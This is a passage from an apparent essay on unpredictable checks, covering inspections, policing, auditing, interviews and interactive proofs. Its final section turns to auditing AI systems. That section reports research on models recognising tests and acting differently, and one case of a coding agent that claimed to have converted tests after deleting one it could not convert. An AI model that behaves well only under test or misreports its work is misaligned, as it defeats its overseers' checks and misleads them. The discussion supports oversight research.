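Vendors also learned how the inspectors searched. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer hake as frozen. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were using one of these tricks. The shoppers found neither trick in uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from any inspected one.

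Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model explains how frequent visits could make this worse. Let *v* be what a vendor earns from selling hake for a day, *F* the fine, and *q* the chance of an inspection as she sees it. Selling openly is worth *v* − *qF* on average. Hiding the fish costs her *c* in lost custom, but lets her escape the fine with probability *g*, so it is worth

*v* − *qF*(1 − *g*) − *c*.

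Suppose *v* is $20, *F* is $200, *c* is $5 and she expects an inspector one day in five. Selling openly would lose her $20 a day on average. Hiding the fish is profitable only if it works more than 62.5% of the time, and a vendor who has never seen an inspection doesn't know how to hide it that reliably, so she stops selling. Each visit raises her estimate of *q*, which discourages her, but it also shows her where inspectors look, which raises *g*.

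If the inspectors come twice as often, hiding has to work more than 81% of the time, but she also gets twice as many chances to learn. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly she learns. In one of the researchers' simulations, frequent visits worked better at first, worse between about the twelfth and the twenty-fourth day, and better again in the long run. The economist Deniz Okat had argued in 2016, for much the same reason, that an auditor can deter more fraud by auditing less often.

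The experiment supports this only weakly. One visit a week reduced hake sales by about 16 points and two visits by about 7, but a gap that large would arise by chance 28% of the time. The researchers also did not specify their tests of learning in advance. The evidence that predictable visits work less well is much stronger than the evidence that frequent visits do.

### Three roads in Rajasthan

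A larger experiment studied the same question with drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, asked local police chiefs to name the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some police stations set up every checkpoint at the best place, usually on the same day each week. Others moved their checkpoints between all three places on random days. A control group held no checkpoints, as had been normal almost everywhere.

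Where police moved the checkpoints around, accidents at night fell by 35% and deaths at night by 36%, though the figure for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. (The paper's abstract attributes reductions of 17% and 25% to rotating checkpoints, but its results section gives those figures as averages over all stations with checkpoints.) The benefit of rotating checkpoints lasted at least three months after police stopped holding them.

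Drivers probably learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. The more often police used a fixed place, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there per night, and this did not happen with rotating checkpoints. At the end of the campaign, police checked the second-best road in every area. In areas with fixed checkpoints on the best road, they caught 32% fewer drunk drivers on the second-best road than in the control areas, so drivers had not simply moved there. Banerjee and his colleagues think that drivers who met a checkpoint on one road began to worry about the others as well. In areas with rotating checkpoints, the reduction was 63%.

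Rotation also brought the police to three roads instead of one, so checkpoints could reach drivers who never used the best road, where the fixed checkpoints were. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from surprise and how much from covering more roads.

The evidence on frequency from India leans the opposite way from Chile's. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials, reports that more frequent checks made surprise checkpoints more effective but did not improve fixed ones. Banerjee and colleagues say their estimates on this point are too noisy to show much. If the difference between the countries is real, it may be because fish vendors can learn to hide fish from inspectors, while drunk drivers have few ways to fool a breathalyser.

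### After the inspector arrives

Hospitals in the United States rarely know the exact day of their main inspection. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most of them, arrives unannounced and stays for several days. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after it, to see whether they fared differently. The data covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 (*Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*).

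According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, or about one fewer death per 550 patients. In major teaching hospitals the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the fall was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74). Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual and kept them for about as long, so they do not seem to have improved the figures by turning people away.

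Nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently. In Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, the researchers say the effect does not seem to come from anything inspectors specifically look at, such as infections caught in hospital. They suggest doctors and nurses were simply more alert.

The study did not compare surprise inspections with announced ones, so it does not show that surprise works better. It does show a limit of surprise, which is that hospital staff can change their behaviour as soon as the inspector walks in, even if they couldn't prepare for her arrival. In the terms of an interactive proof, they have not committed to their behaviour before the check. An unannounced visit gives reliable information about things that staff can't alter in a few minutes, such as last month's drug records or the date on a fire extinguisher, but less about how carefully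 they wash their hands when nobody is looking.

### What a coin has that an inspector lacks

A prover who has watched a thousand fair coin tosses knows no more about the next one than a prover who has watched none. If *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the challenges, and the verifier tosses fresh coins for each, then for every possible challenge *c*

Pr[*C*ₖ₊₁ = *c*, given *C*₁, …, *C*ₖ] = Pr[*C*ₖ₊₁ = *c*].

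The false-pass bound for repeated rounds of the tasting test depends on this.

Inspectors have routes, habits and budgets, and any of these can help people predict the next visit from past ones. Suppose the factory inspector promises to visit once a week, on a weekday she draws at random. On Sunday evening, nobody can predict the day. But if she comes on Monday, the manager knows he is safe until the following week, and if she has not come by Thursday evening, he knows she will come on Friday. A manager who breaks the rules only after the week's visit gets an average of two safe days out of five.

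She could draw lots every morning instead, with a 20% chance of a visit each time. Then no day is safe, but in about a third of weeks she doesn't come at all, and her workload becomes erratic. If she is responsible for five factories, she can keep her workload steady by drawing one of the five every morning, including those she has already visited. She then makes exactly one visit a day, and each factory faces a 20% chance of a visit every day, whatever happened before.

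Unpredictable timing stops people from learning when a check will come, but they can still learn how it works. Studying Freivalds' test doesn't help a liar, because a random probe catches any wrong matrix at least half the time. But the Chilean inspectors rarely fined "frozen" hake, so a vendor who had noticed this was fairly safe on any day. When people can learn a loophole like this, the probability of detection falls with experience, and choosing inspection dates at random does not restore it. The inspectors would have had to close the loophole or vary how they searched.

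### Can people do without the coin?

An inspector might try to make random choices in her head instead of rolling dice. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by asking them to write down imaginary coin tosses. People typically switch between heads and tails too often, because long runs don't look random to them. In *Making Sense of Randomness* (1997), Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold reviewed this research and put the typical rate of switching at about 60%, compared with 50% for a real coin.

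That is enough to weaken the tasting test. Suppose the novice imagines her tosses and tells the expert after each round whether he was right. If both cups hold the same drink, he can guess each time that she has done the opposite of what she did in the previous round, and he will be right 60% of the time. He will then pass ten rounds about once in 200 attempts, instead of once in 1,024. She could make up for this habit by running fourteen rounds, but she may have other habits that she doesn't know about.

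In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that looked for such habits. A person chose left or right, and the machine tried to predict the choice from how that person had played after earlier wins and losses. Even with a tiny memory, it was right about 53% of the time over nearly 10,000 rounds. That advantage is small, but luck alone would almost never produce it over so many rounds.

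People can learn to randomise better, though using dice takes no practice. In 1986 the psychologist Allen Neuringer gave volunteers repeated feedback on how their sequences differed from random ones, and after long practice their sequences passed the same statistical tests as a computer's. People also seem to randomise better when an opponent is trying to outguess them than when an experimenter asks for a random sequence.

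Financial auditors often rely on their own sense of randomness. In haphazard sampling, an auditor picks items from a file or list without any system and tries to avoid bias. In experiments by the accounting researcher Thomas Hall and his colleagues, irrelevant features such as an item's size, colour or position influenced which items people picked.

Suppose 10% of the invoices in a file are false, and an auditor choosing haphazardly is only a fifth as likely to pick any given false invoice as any given genuine one. Thirty random draws would find at least one false invoice about 96% of the time, but thirty of her picks would do so only about 48% of the time. She would need about 144 picks to match the thirty random draws, and she can't work that out because she doesn't know her own bias. A fraudster who has watched her for several years may know it better than she does.

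### Writing surprise into the rules

In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused HealthSouth, a company that ran rehabilitation hospitals, of inventing profits. According to the complaint, the company's accountants knew that the auditors didn't question additions of less than a certain value to a hospital's assets, so they spread invented assets across many hospitals in small amounts.

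Auditing standards now try to prevent this. International Standard on Auditing 240, which deals with fraud, requires auditors to make the choice, timing and extent of their procedures partly unpredictable. The equivalent American standard gives examples, such as testing accounts that auditors would normally consider too small or too safe to check, arriving unannounced, and visiting different branches from year to year. An auditor who had sometimes checked HealthSouth's small additions might have found an invented one.

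The standards call for surprise but not for known probabilities, so an auditor can comply by changing one or two procedures a year on a hunch. The international standard on sampling also permits haphazard selection, except in statistical sampling, though under it auditors should avoid habits such as always skipping the first or last entry on a page.

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program by researchers at the University of Southern California, to decide when to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. Officers can change its schedules, but if they do so often, the schedules will again reflect the officers' habits.

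The program assumes that an attacker watches for weeks before choosing a target, so he may know how often each place has a patrol but not where the next one will be. It does not give every place the same chance. Suppose one patrol has to protect two terminals, and an attack would do three times as much damage at the busy one as at the quiet one. Assume that the patrol prevents any attack where it is present. In units of the damage at the quiet terminal, the results are:

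| Share of days at the busy terminal | Average damage from attacking the busy terminal | Average damage from attacking the quiet terminal | Damage if the attacker picks the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best plan is to choose a terminal at random each day, with a three-in-four chance of choosing the busy one. The police could publish that figure without weakening the plan, as long as they kept each day's draw secret. In this example, patrolling the two terminals equally often is worse than always staying at the busy one, so choosing at random helps only with suitable probabilities.

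Researchers can't easily test whether ARMOR prevents attacks, because attacks on airports are rare. The case for it rests mainly on the mathematics and on estimates of what an attacker would want to hit. An attacker with other aims might find a weak point in a schedule that is balanced according to those estimates.

### When is it better to announce the check?

The economist Edward Lazear defended predictable checks in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). Critics of school testing complain that teachers cover only what will be on the test. Lazear replied that some pupils would otherwise learn nothing, and he used the example of police who have too few cars to patrol a road.

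Suppose a road has ten stretches, and the police have one car, which can watch one stretch. On each stretch, a driver can save £10 worth of time by speeding, and he keeps that gain even if he is fined. If the police choose the stretch at random and hide the car, he compares the £10 with the fine he would pay on average. If they announce where the car is, he slows down there and speeds everywhere else.

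| Police cars | Fine | Average fine per stretch if the cars are hidden | Stretches with speeding, cars hidden | Stretches with speeding, cars announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £60 | £6 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | £60 | £12 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | £120 | £12 | 0 | 9 |

If the police have one car and the fine is £60, hiding the car's location deters no one, so they do better to announce it and make one stretch safe. With a second car or a £120 fine, secrecy makes the whole road safe. Secrecy is the better choice when the deterrence condition from the previous section is met.

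Real drivers gain different amounts from speeding, which favours secrecy more than the table suggests. If half the drivers would gain only £5 by speeding, a single hidden car and a £60 fine would deter that half on all ten stretches and cut speeding by 50%, compared with 10% if the car's position were announced. Announcing works better only when the hidden threat would deter very few people.

The effort of learning matters in the same way for exams. Suppose a syllabus has ten topics, the exam will cover one of them, and a student is willing to work up to ten hours for a good mark. If the topic is secret, each one he studies has a one in ten chance of coming up, so he will spend up to an hour on it. A quick student who needs half an hour per topic learns all ten, while a slow student who needs two hours learns none. If the teacher announces the topic, both students learn that one and ignore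 the other nine. Lazear concluded that teachers should tell young children and slow learners what will be on the test, and leave more advanced students to guess.

Similar logic appears in the other studies. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an agency with very few inspectors does best in the long run by concentrating on one market and giving up on the other. Banerjee and colleagues used their data from Rajasthan to simulate other police campaigns. Drivers there started with little idea of what the police would do, and under those conditions the best campaign lasted about 100 days. If drivers had known from the start how intense and how long the campaign would be, the best one would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road, mainly to show everyone that the campaign had begun. Even the EPA's published calendar probably did some good, since Zou found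 that pollution fell on monitored days without rising on the others.

But announcing a check makes its result much less informative. When the teacher announces the topic, the quick student and the slow one both get full marks after learning a tenth of the syllabus, and nobody can tell from the marks what they know about the rest. If the topic were secret, the exam would accurately show that the slow student had learned nothing. The EPA's calendar had the same drawback, because it made the official readings too low when they mattered most. Lazear's argument therefore applies to checks meant mainly to change behaviour. If the purpose is to find out whether a claim is true, as in an interactive proof, the verifier gains nothing by revealing the question early.

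An authority with enough resources can announce some of its checks and hide the rest. Suppose the police have three cars to cover ten stretches of road, one of which passes a school, and the fine for speeding is £60. Most drivers gain £10 by speeding on a stretch, but a few are in a hurry and gain £30. If the police hide all three cars at random, speeding costs an average of £18 in fines per stretch, so ordinary drivers obey everywhere and hurried ones speed everywhere, including past the school. If the police instead keep one car visible outside the school and hide the other two among the remaining nine stretches, the average fine on those stretches falls to about £13, which is still more than the £10 ordinary drivers gain. They continue to obey everywhere, and the hurried drivers slow down past the school.

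## Do surprise questions expose people who do not know or are lying?

Examiners and detectives also use surprise, asking questions that nobody could have prepared for. A surprise question may test whether the speaker understands the subject, whether he has rehearsed a story, or whether his claim is true. Someone can understand the subject and answer spontaneously while defending a false claim.

Surprise questions can fail to expose an expert who is sincerely wrong. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the heat escaping through the ground that the Earth had solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago. The planet is about 4.5 billion years old. Thomson had wrongly assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only as it does through solid rock. If he had defended the calculation as a thesis, an examiner could have asked about that assumption.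 But Thomson understood the physics of heat better than almost any examiner, and he would have needed no script because the work was his own. He would have given a sensible answer, and nobody knew enough about the interior to refute it. His former assistant John Perry challenged the assumption in 1895 with a rival calculation.

In the tasting test, the expert can answer reliably only if the drinks differ, but few interview questions test the truth of a claim in this way. "How did you get this figure?" can have a good answer even if the figure is wrong. An actor who has memorised a correct proof will stumble at the first follow-up question, even though the theorem is true.

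### Did you really have lunch together?

Psychologists have mostly studied whether surprise questions expose a rehearsed story. They reason that a liar prepares answers to the questions he expects and has to invent the rest, while a truth-teller can answer both kinds from memory.

Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs were lying. The interviewer saw each person alone and began with the usual opening questions. The interviewer then asked about places and times, such as where the two had sat in relation to the front door, and had each person draw the restaurant's layout. The lying pairs contradicted each other more than the honest pairs did, but only on the unexpected questions. By comparing partners' answers, the researchers could classify up to 80% of people correctly, and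 the drawings were especially useful. The 80% figure is the best result from several measures, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy a little.

Surprise questions may also help when only one person is interviewed. In *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers*, 40 people performed five tasks in a room, while 40 others watched the room through a window and made up a story about doing five tasks there. The interviewer paired each predictable question with an unexpected one about the same events from another point in space or time. The liars gave less visual and spatial detail when answering the unexpected questions, according to a summary in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (2019).

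That later study, which asked about plans for the future, did not find this effect. Its liars planned to install a virus on a network computer, and its truth-tellers planned to install a presentation program. An interviewer stopped them on the way and asked both expected and unexpected questions. The liars' answers scored no lower than the truth-tellers' for plausibility or detail, whether people or software did the scoring. The unexpected questions only made everyone's answers longer.

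### Can the interviewer tell?

Most of these experiments measured differences between transcripts afterwards, but a border guard has to decide while the person is standing there. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) tested whether surprise questions help with that decision.

Sixty students at the University of Sussex planned a route across the campus and fetched boxes from a remote building. Another sixty read the same instructions, looked at the same map and had five minutes to prepare a false story about having done the task. All 120 expected an extra £5 if the interviewer believed them. Ten doctoral students conducted twelve interviews each, without knowing who was lying. Each interview had ten questions. The first five were general, and the last five were either also general, about how the person had planned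 the task, or about places and times, such as where the boxes were in relation to the door. In a second experiment, 111 visitors to a university open day read transcripts of the last five answers and made their own judgements.

| Last five questions | Truth-tellers the interviewers believed | Liars the interviewers caught | Truth-tellers the readers believed | Liars the readers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
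| General | 75% | 20% | 60% | 43% |
| About planning | 60% | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| About places and times | 75% | 55% | 67% | 70% |

The interviewers were right 54% of the time overall, which is no better than guessing. Questions about planning didn't help them. But CREST's *Interview Tactics*, a guide for practitioners from a British research centre on security threats, cites evidence that liars give less detail about process than truth-tellers do. Parkhouse and Ormerod suggest that a question about planning may even help a liar, since he can fill the answer with thoughts he might have had.

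They conclude that the benefits of surprise seem limited to judgements made after the interview. The figures for questions about places and times don't support that distinction very well, since interviewers were right 65% of the time and readers 68%. Only the readers' result is clearly better than chance, largely because there were 111 readers and only 40 such interviews. The experiment doesn't settle whether an interviewer can benefit from surprise on the spot.

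The researchers found that surprise questions made the interview harder for liars and honest people by about the same amount. This undermines the theory, which predicts that they make it harder for liars and leave it much the same for everyone else. The researchers worry that careless use of the technique could lead interviewers to mistake honest people for liars.

*A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies, 14 of which directly compared newer interviewing methods with a standard one. Verdicts were right 71% of the time with the new methods and 56% with the standard one. But the new methods included making interviews mentally harder and getting people to say more, as well as asking unexpected questions, so the 71% doesn't measure the effect of surprise alone. The communication researcher Timothy Levine and his colleagues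 objected that the average mixed verdicts by people with classifications by statistical formulas. When they separated the two, the formulas were right 78% of the time and people 62%. A formula can look more accurate than it is if researchers test it on the interviews they used to build it, and an interviewer has no formula to consult.

In *Finding a needle in a haystack*, Ormerod and Dando (2015) compared two ways of screening passengers in a randomised, double-blind field trial at international airports. Few of the passengers were deceptive, as in normal airport screening. Security agents who looked for suspicious behaviour detected fewer than 5% of the deceptive passengers, while those who questioned passengers to test their accounts detected 66%.

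Unexpected questions are one of six principles behind the method, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from surprise. Ormerod and Dando also market their products through a company named after it, which is a reason to want an independent repetition. (Ormerod deserves some credit for publishing the Sussex results, which cast doubt on an ingredient of his own method.)

A 66% detection rate still misses about a third of deceptive passengers, and its value depends on how many honest passengers the agents wrongly suspect. Suppose one passenger in 1,000 is deceptive and agents suspect 5% of the honest ones. Among 100,000 passengers, they would catch 66 of the 100 deceptive ones but also suspect 4,995 honest ones, so only about one suspect in 77 would be deceptive.

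### What an oral examination samples

An examiner can recognise a wrong answer more easily than a detective can, because she usually knows the subject. Her main difficulty is that she has time for only a few questions. An oral examination is therefore a spot-check of what the candidate knows, and the usual arithmetic of spot-checks applies if she draws her questions at random from the whole syllabus.

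Suppose a good candidate can answer 90% of the possible questions and a weak one 60%. The last column shows a candidate who also knows 90% but is so nervous that he answers only 75% correctly.

| Questions | Correct answers needed | Good candidate passes | Weak candidate passes | Good but nervous candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% | 63% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% | 41% |
| 20 | 14 | 99.8% | 25% | 79% |

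Going from five questions to twenty makes the exam much better at distinguishing the good candidate from the weak one, but it also makes the nervous candidate more likely to fail. Extra questions average out bad luck but not his nerves, which make every answer worse and keep his average below the pass mark. In the terms of interactive proofs, failing someone who knows the subject is a failure of completeness. Lowering the pass mark would help him but let through five times as many weak candidates, so it would be better to make him less nervous.

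Real oral examinations sample less widely than twenty separate questions would. An examiner who asks four follow-up questions about one topic learns whether the candidate understands it or has memorised a paragraph about it, but learns little about the rest of the syllabus. Oral exams also have a poor reputation for consistent marking. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, cite two reviews which found that this problem shrinks when examiners share a marking scheme and fix their criteria in advance. They argue that universities gave up oral exams mainly because of the cost.

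### An examiner that never gets tired

Universities have returned to the oral exam because a good essay no longer shows that the student who wrote it understands it. Fortune (2026) quotes Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University (NYU), on instructors who feel they need to look students in the eye and ask whether they know the material. Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches a course on managing AI products at NYU's business school, noticed that many students handed in thoughtful analyses but couldn't explain a single decision in them.

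He and Konstantinos Rizakos built an AI examiner that talks to students over the internet. It asks each student about their own project and then about a case from the course, and makes up follow-up questions based on the answers. Three language models from different companies mark the transcript separately, then read one another's reasons and revise their marks. Thirty-six students took the exam in late 2025, for an average of 22 minutes, and 37 took it in spring 2026, for 30 minutes. Marking cost less than a dollar per student.

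In 2025 the developers gave the examiner a list of eight cases and told it to choose one at random. It chose the same case, about the property company Zillow, in six of the first seven exams. With a fair draw, one of the eight cases would come up that often in only about one of every 5,000 sets of seven exams. When the developers removed Zillow from the list, the examiner used a case on predictive policing in 14 of the next 22 exams. Students could take the exam on any of nine days, so early candidates could have told later ones what to expect. The problem matched the human habits described in the previous section, and so did the solution. In 2026 an ordinary program drew the case, and all eight came up, none in more than 22% of exams. NYU Stern's *Viva*, the page for the current version, says that "The model never picks at random". More than 1,000 students have now taken an exam on the system.

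The three models' marks became quite consistent after they read one another's reasons. The share of items with identical scores rose from 29% to 74% in 2025 and from 49% to 86% in 2026. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, for the reason Levy gave about experts who copy one another. The models may also share a blind spot. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say that consistent marks needn't be correct, and that nobody has yet compared the marks with those of experts who hadn't seen them. The instructor and a teaching assistant marked all the 2025 exams themselves. The instructor's marks were closest to those of the most lenient model, but he accepted most of the stricter marks after reading the evidence for them, so this was hardly an independent test.

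Among students who answered a survey, 70% in 2025 and 66% in 2026 thought the exam had tested their real understanding. Most also found it more stressful than a written exam (83% in 2025 and 63% in 2026). The examiner's design caused some of this stress. In 2025, 31% of its questions combined two or more questions, and after a five-second pause it asked if the student was still there. It spoke in the cloned voice of a professor giving a keynote speech, which students called aggressive and condescending. By 2026 the developers had changed the voice and cut the share of combined questions to 11%. They made several changes at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them reduced the stress.

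The format can also cause students who know the material to do badly if they think in a second language, stutter, or need longer to form a sentence. One international student said the difficulty was sometimes putting her thoughts into English under pressure rather than knowing the answer. Yet some students with anxiety-related accommodations found the machine less stressful than their usual exams. Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend adjustable time limits, an ungraded practice run and a written alternative, and admit that they haven't checked whether the marks are fair to different groups.

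### Who wrote the essay?

According to Fortune's *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment* (2026), Ipeirotis wanted to find out whether students knew what their team had done, had left the work to others or had handed everything to AI. The exam is a good test of what students know, but it gives only indirect evidence about who did the work. A student could let a chatbot write his report and then study it until he could answer any follow-up question. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept this, because by then he would have learned the material. That may be good enough for a teacher, but a university needs other evidence to prove misconduct. An honest student may also struggle to explain a choice he made two months ago.

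A determined cheat can also get help during the exam. Students had to record themselves on video, but the researchers concede that a fluent speaker repeating answers from an earpiece might leave no trace in the recording or transcript.

Outside help of this kind doesn't matter in the tasting test. If the expert secretly consults a laboratory and answers correctly every time, the drinks still differ, and that was all he claimed. In an exam, the claim is about the person answering, so the examiner has to know that the answers are that person's own.

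### Questioning in separate rooms

Keeping people from helping each other can also test whether their story is true. In the Greek version of the Book of Daniel, two elders accuse a woman named Susanna of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each what kind of tree it was. They had not agreed on this detail, so one says a mastic and the other an oak, which exposes the lie.

Liars who expect questions tend to agree on a story. In *Getting into the minds of pairs of liars and truth tellers*, Vrij, Mann and colleagues gave 20 lying pairs and 20 honest pairs a chance to prepare for an interview, and more of the lying pairs used it. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson allowed for such preparation when they turned separate questioning into a mathematical model in 1988. In their model, a verifier questions two or more provers, who may plan any strategy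 beforehand. Once the questioning begins, the provers can't communicate with each other or overhear each other's questions.

*Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, describes a method in which the verifier puts all her questions to one prover, then picks one of them at random and puts it to his partner. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions he has already heard. The partner hears only one question and doesn't know what else she asked, so whatever the two have planned, his answers amount to a fixed list, with one answer for each possible question.

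Suppose she asks twenty questions. If the prover who hears them all departs from the book even once, she has at least a 1 in 20 chance of picking a question that reveals it. If the claim is false and she has designed her questions so that no fixed book would satisfy her, he has to depart from the book in every round. He and his partner would then survive sixty rounds less than 5% of the time. This limit holds even if they confer between rounds, as long as she draws fresh questions each time.

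Babai and colleagues proved that separating provers makes a very large class of claims checkable. Claims in NP have short written proofs, but those in NEXP may need exponentially long ones. A claim of a hundred symbols could need a proof of 2^100 symbols, more than anyone could read in the lifetime of the universe. The theorem is MIP = NEXP, where MIP (multi-prover interactive proofs) is the class of claims that a verifier with limited time can check by questioning separated provers, and two provers are enough.

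The method builds on sumcheck. In the dinner-party example, the verifier computed the final value herself by putting three numbers into a formula. Here that value comes from the enormous proof, so she has to ask for it, and separation assures her that the answer wasn't made up to suit the conversation. As with the PCP theorem, she must also test that the answers in the book are close to a polynomial.

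With one prover, the verifier can check only the claims in PSPACE, which most researchers expect to be a smaller class than NEXP, the class she can check with several provers. Randomness provably lets her check more claims when there are several provers, though nobody has proved this for a single prover. Without randomness, she could check only claims in NP even by questioning several provers, and mathematicians have proved that NP is smaller than NEXP.

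Detectives gain much less from questioning people in separate rooms. Suppose honest pairs agree on 90% of the details of a lunch and lying pairs on 60%, because both liars make some of the same guesses (most people would say they sat by the window). These chances are the same as for the good and weak candidates in the exam table. If the detective asks five questions and allows one mismatch, 8% of honest pairs fail and 34% of lying pairs pass. Separate copies of an AI model might match even more often without any contact, since they are likely to invent the same details.

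Two friends who had lunch together on Monday can claim it was on Tuesday and still answer almost any number of surprise questions consistently, because they are describing a real lunch. In an interactive proof with two provers, the verifier checks the provers' answers against the claim as well as against each other. A detective needs outside evidence, such as a receipt or a witness, to check which day the lunch took place.

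The detective also has to avoid passing information between the suspects herself, for example by telling one that his friend has already mentioned the wine. Babai and colleagues point out that even the timing of messages could carry information between provers, and that a schedule fixed in advance prevents this.

### What the examiner cannot calculate

The Sussex readers believed 30% of the liars who had answered questions about places and times. That figure is an average for students who had five minutes to prepare and £5 to gain, not a false-pass bound. A professional fraudster with a month to prepare might do far better. A bound would have to hold for the best liar, including one who has read the research and drawn a floor plan of the restaurant. Asking more questions doesn't produce a bound, because a liar who copes well with the first surprise is likely to cope well with the next. The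 rounds aren't independent, so the chances of passing each one can't simply be multiplied together.

An examiner who asks random questions and has a good marking scheme can estimate what share of the syllabus a candidate knows. But this depends on her recognising wrong answers, and a doctoral candidate often knows more about his topic than she does. If he answers a surprise question with a confident but false account of his own method, she may have no way to tell it is false.

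She can sometimes choose a question whose answer she can check. For example, she could pick a page of his laboratory notebook at random, ask him to reproduce the calculation on it, and compare his result with the figure in the thesis. She needs to be able to follow the arithmetic, but not to know as much as he does. Even then, she would only be checking that he did the calculation correctly, as Kelvin did.

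## What changes when the one being checked is an AI system?

Commitment and repetition are much easier to arrange with an AI system than with a person. A doctoral candidate can lose his notebooks, and he remembers what the examiner asked him last time. The company that runs an AI system can keep everything the system has produced, and can ask it the same question a thousand times, clearing the conversation after each answer. Surprise is harder to achieve than it looks, because a system that recognises a test when it arrives can adjust its behaviour then, without having predicted the test.

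### Staged tests and finished work

There are two ways to check how an AI system behaves. A staged test gives the system an invented task, such as repairing a program in a folder that also holds a file the system isn't permitted to open. A random audit samples the record of tasks the system has already done for real users.

A staged test can come at an unpredictable time and still fail to reveal how an AI system normally behaves, just as hospital staff can change their behaviour once a surprise inspector walks in. If a system breaks the rules in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, the tests it recognises will show no violations.

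| Share of staged tests the system recognises | Fault rate in the tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 59 |
| 80% | 1% | 299 |
| 98% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

An auditor who draws finished tasks from the record needs 59 of them, however good the system is at detecting tests, because nothing it detects after the work is done can change that work. The system may have behaved well all along only because any task might have been a test, but in that case it also behaved well for its users.

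The record has to be complete, out of the system's reach, and detailed enough to show what the system did, not just what it reported. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent announced that it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. An auditor who read only the announcement would have passed it. At a rate of 2%, a random sample of thirty sessions has about a 45% chance of including a case like this. The sessions came from a public collection and from the researchers' own organisation, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

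Checks of finished work cover only situations that have already come up. To learn before release how a new model will behave, or how a model will behave in a rare emergency, a checker has to stage a test situation.

### How well do models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roughly, given a random test and a random real conversation, it would pick out the test 83% of the time. On agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps, the best score was 0.95. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on those tasks, so the people who designed the tests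 could have spotted the clues themselves.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large American companies did better than its predecessors. These figures can't safely be compared with the 2025 ones, because the transcripts were different and Li and colleagues found that the results depended on which model had written the "real" conversations. The results also depended on how the question was worded, and a wording that worked well for one model could leave another scoring close to chance.

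In both studies, researchers asked the model whether it was looking at a test. Nobody asks that in the middle of a task, so other evidence is needed to show whether a model notices unprompted. Some models write out their reasoning and may mention a test there. The lack of a mention is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed, because models that don't reason in writing hardly ever mention tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple statistical readout could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six. This shows that the models' internal activity contains the information, though a model may not use it.

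Companies now report such measurements in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge score transcripts of staged tests, using readouts of the model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the transcripts the judge linked the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

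### Does recognising a test change the result?

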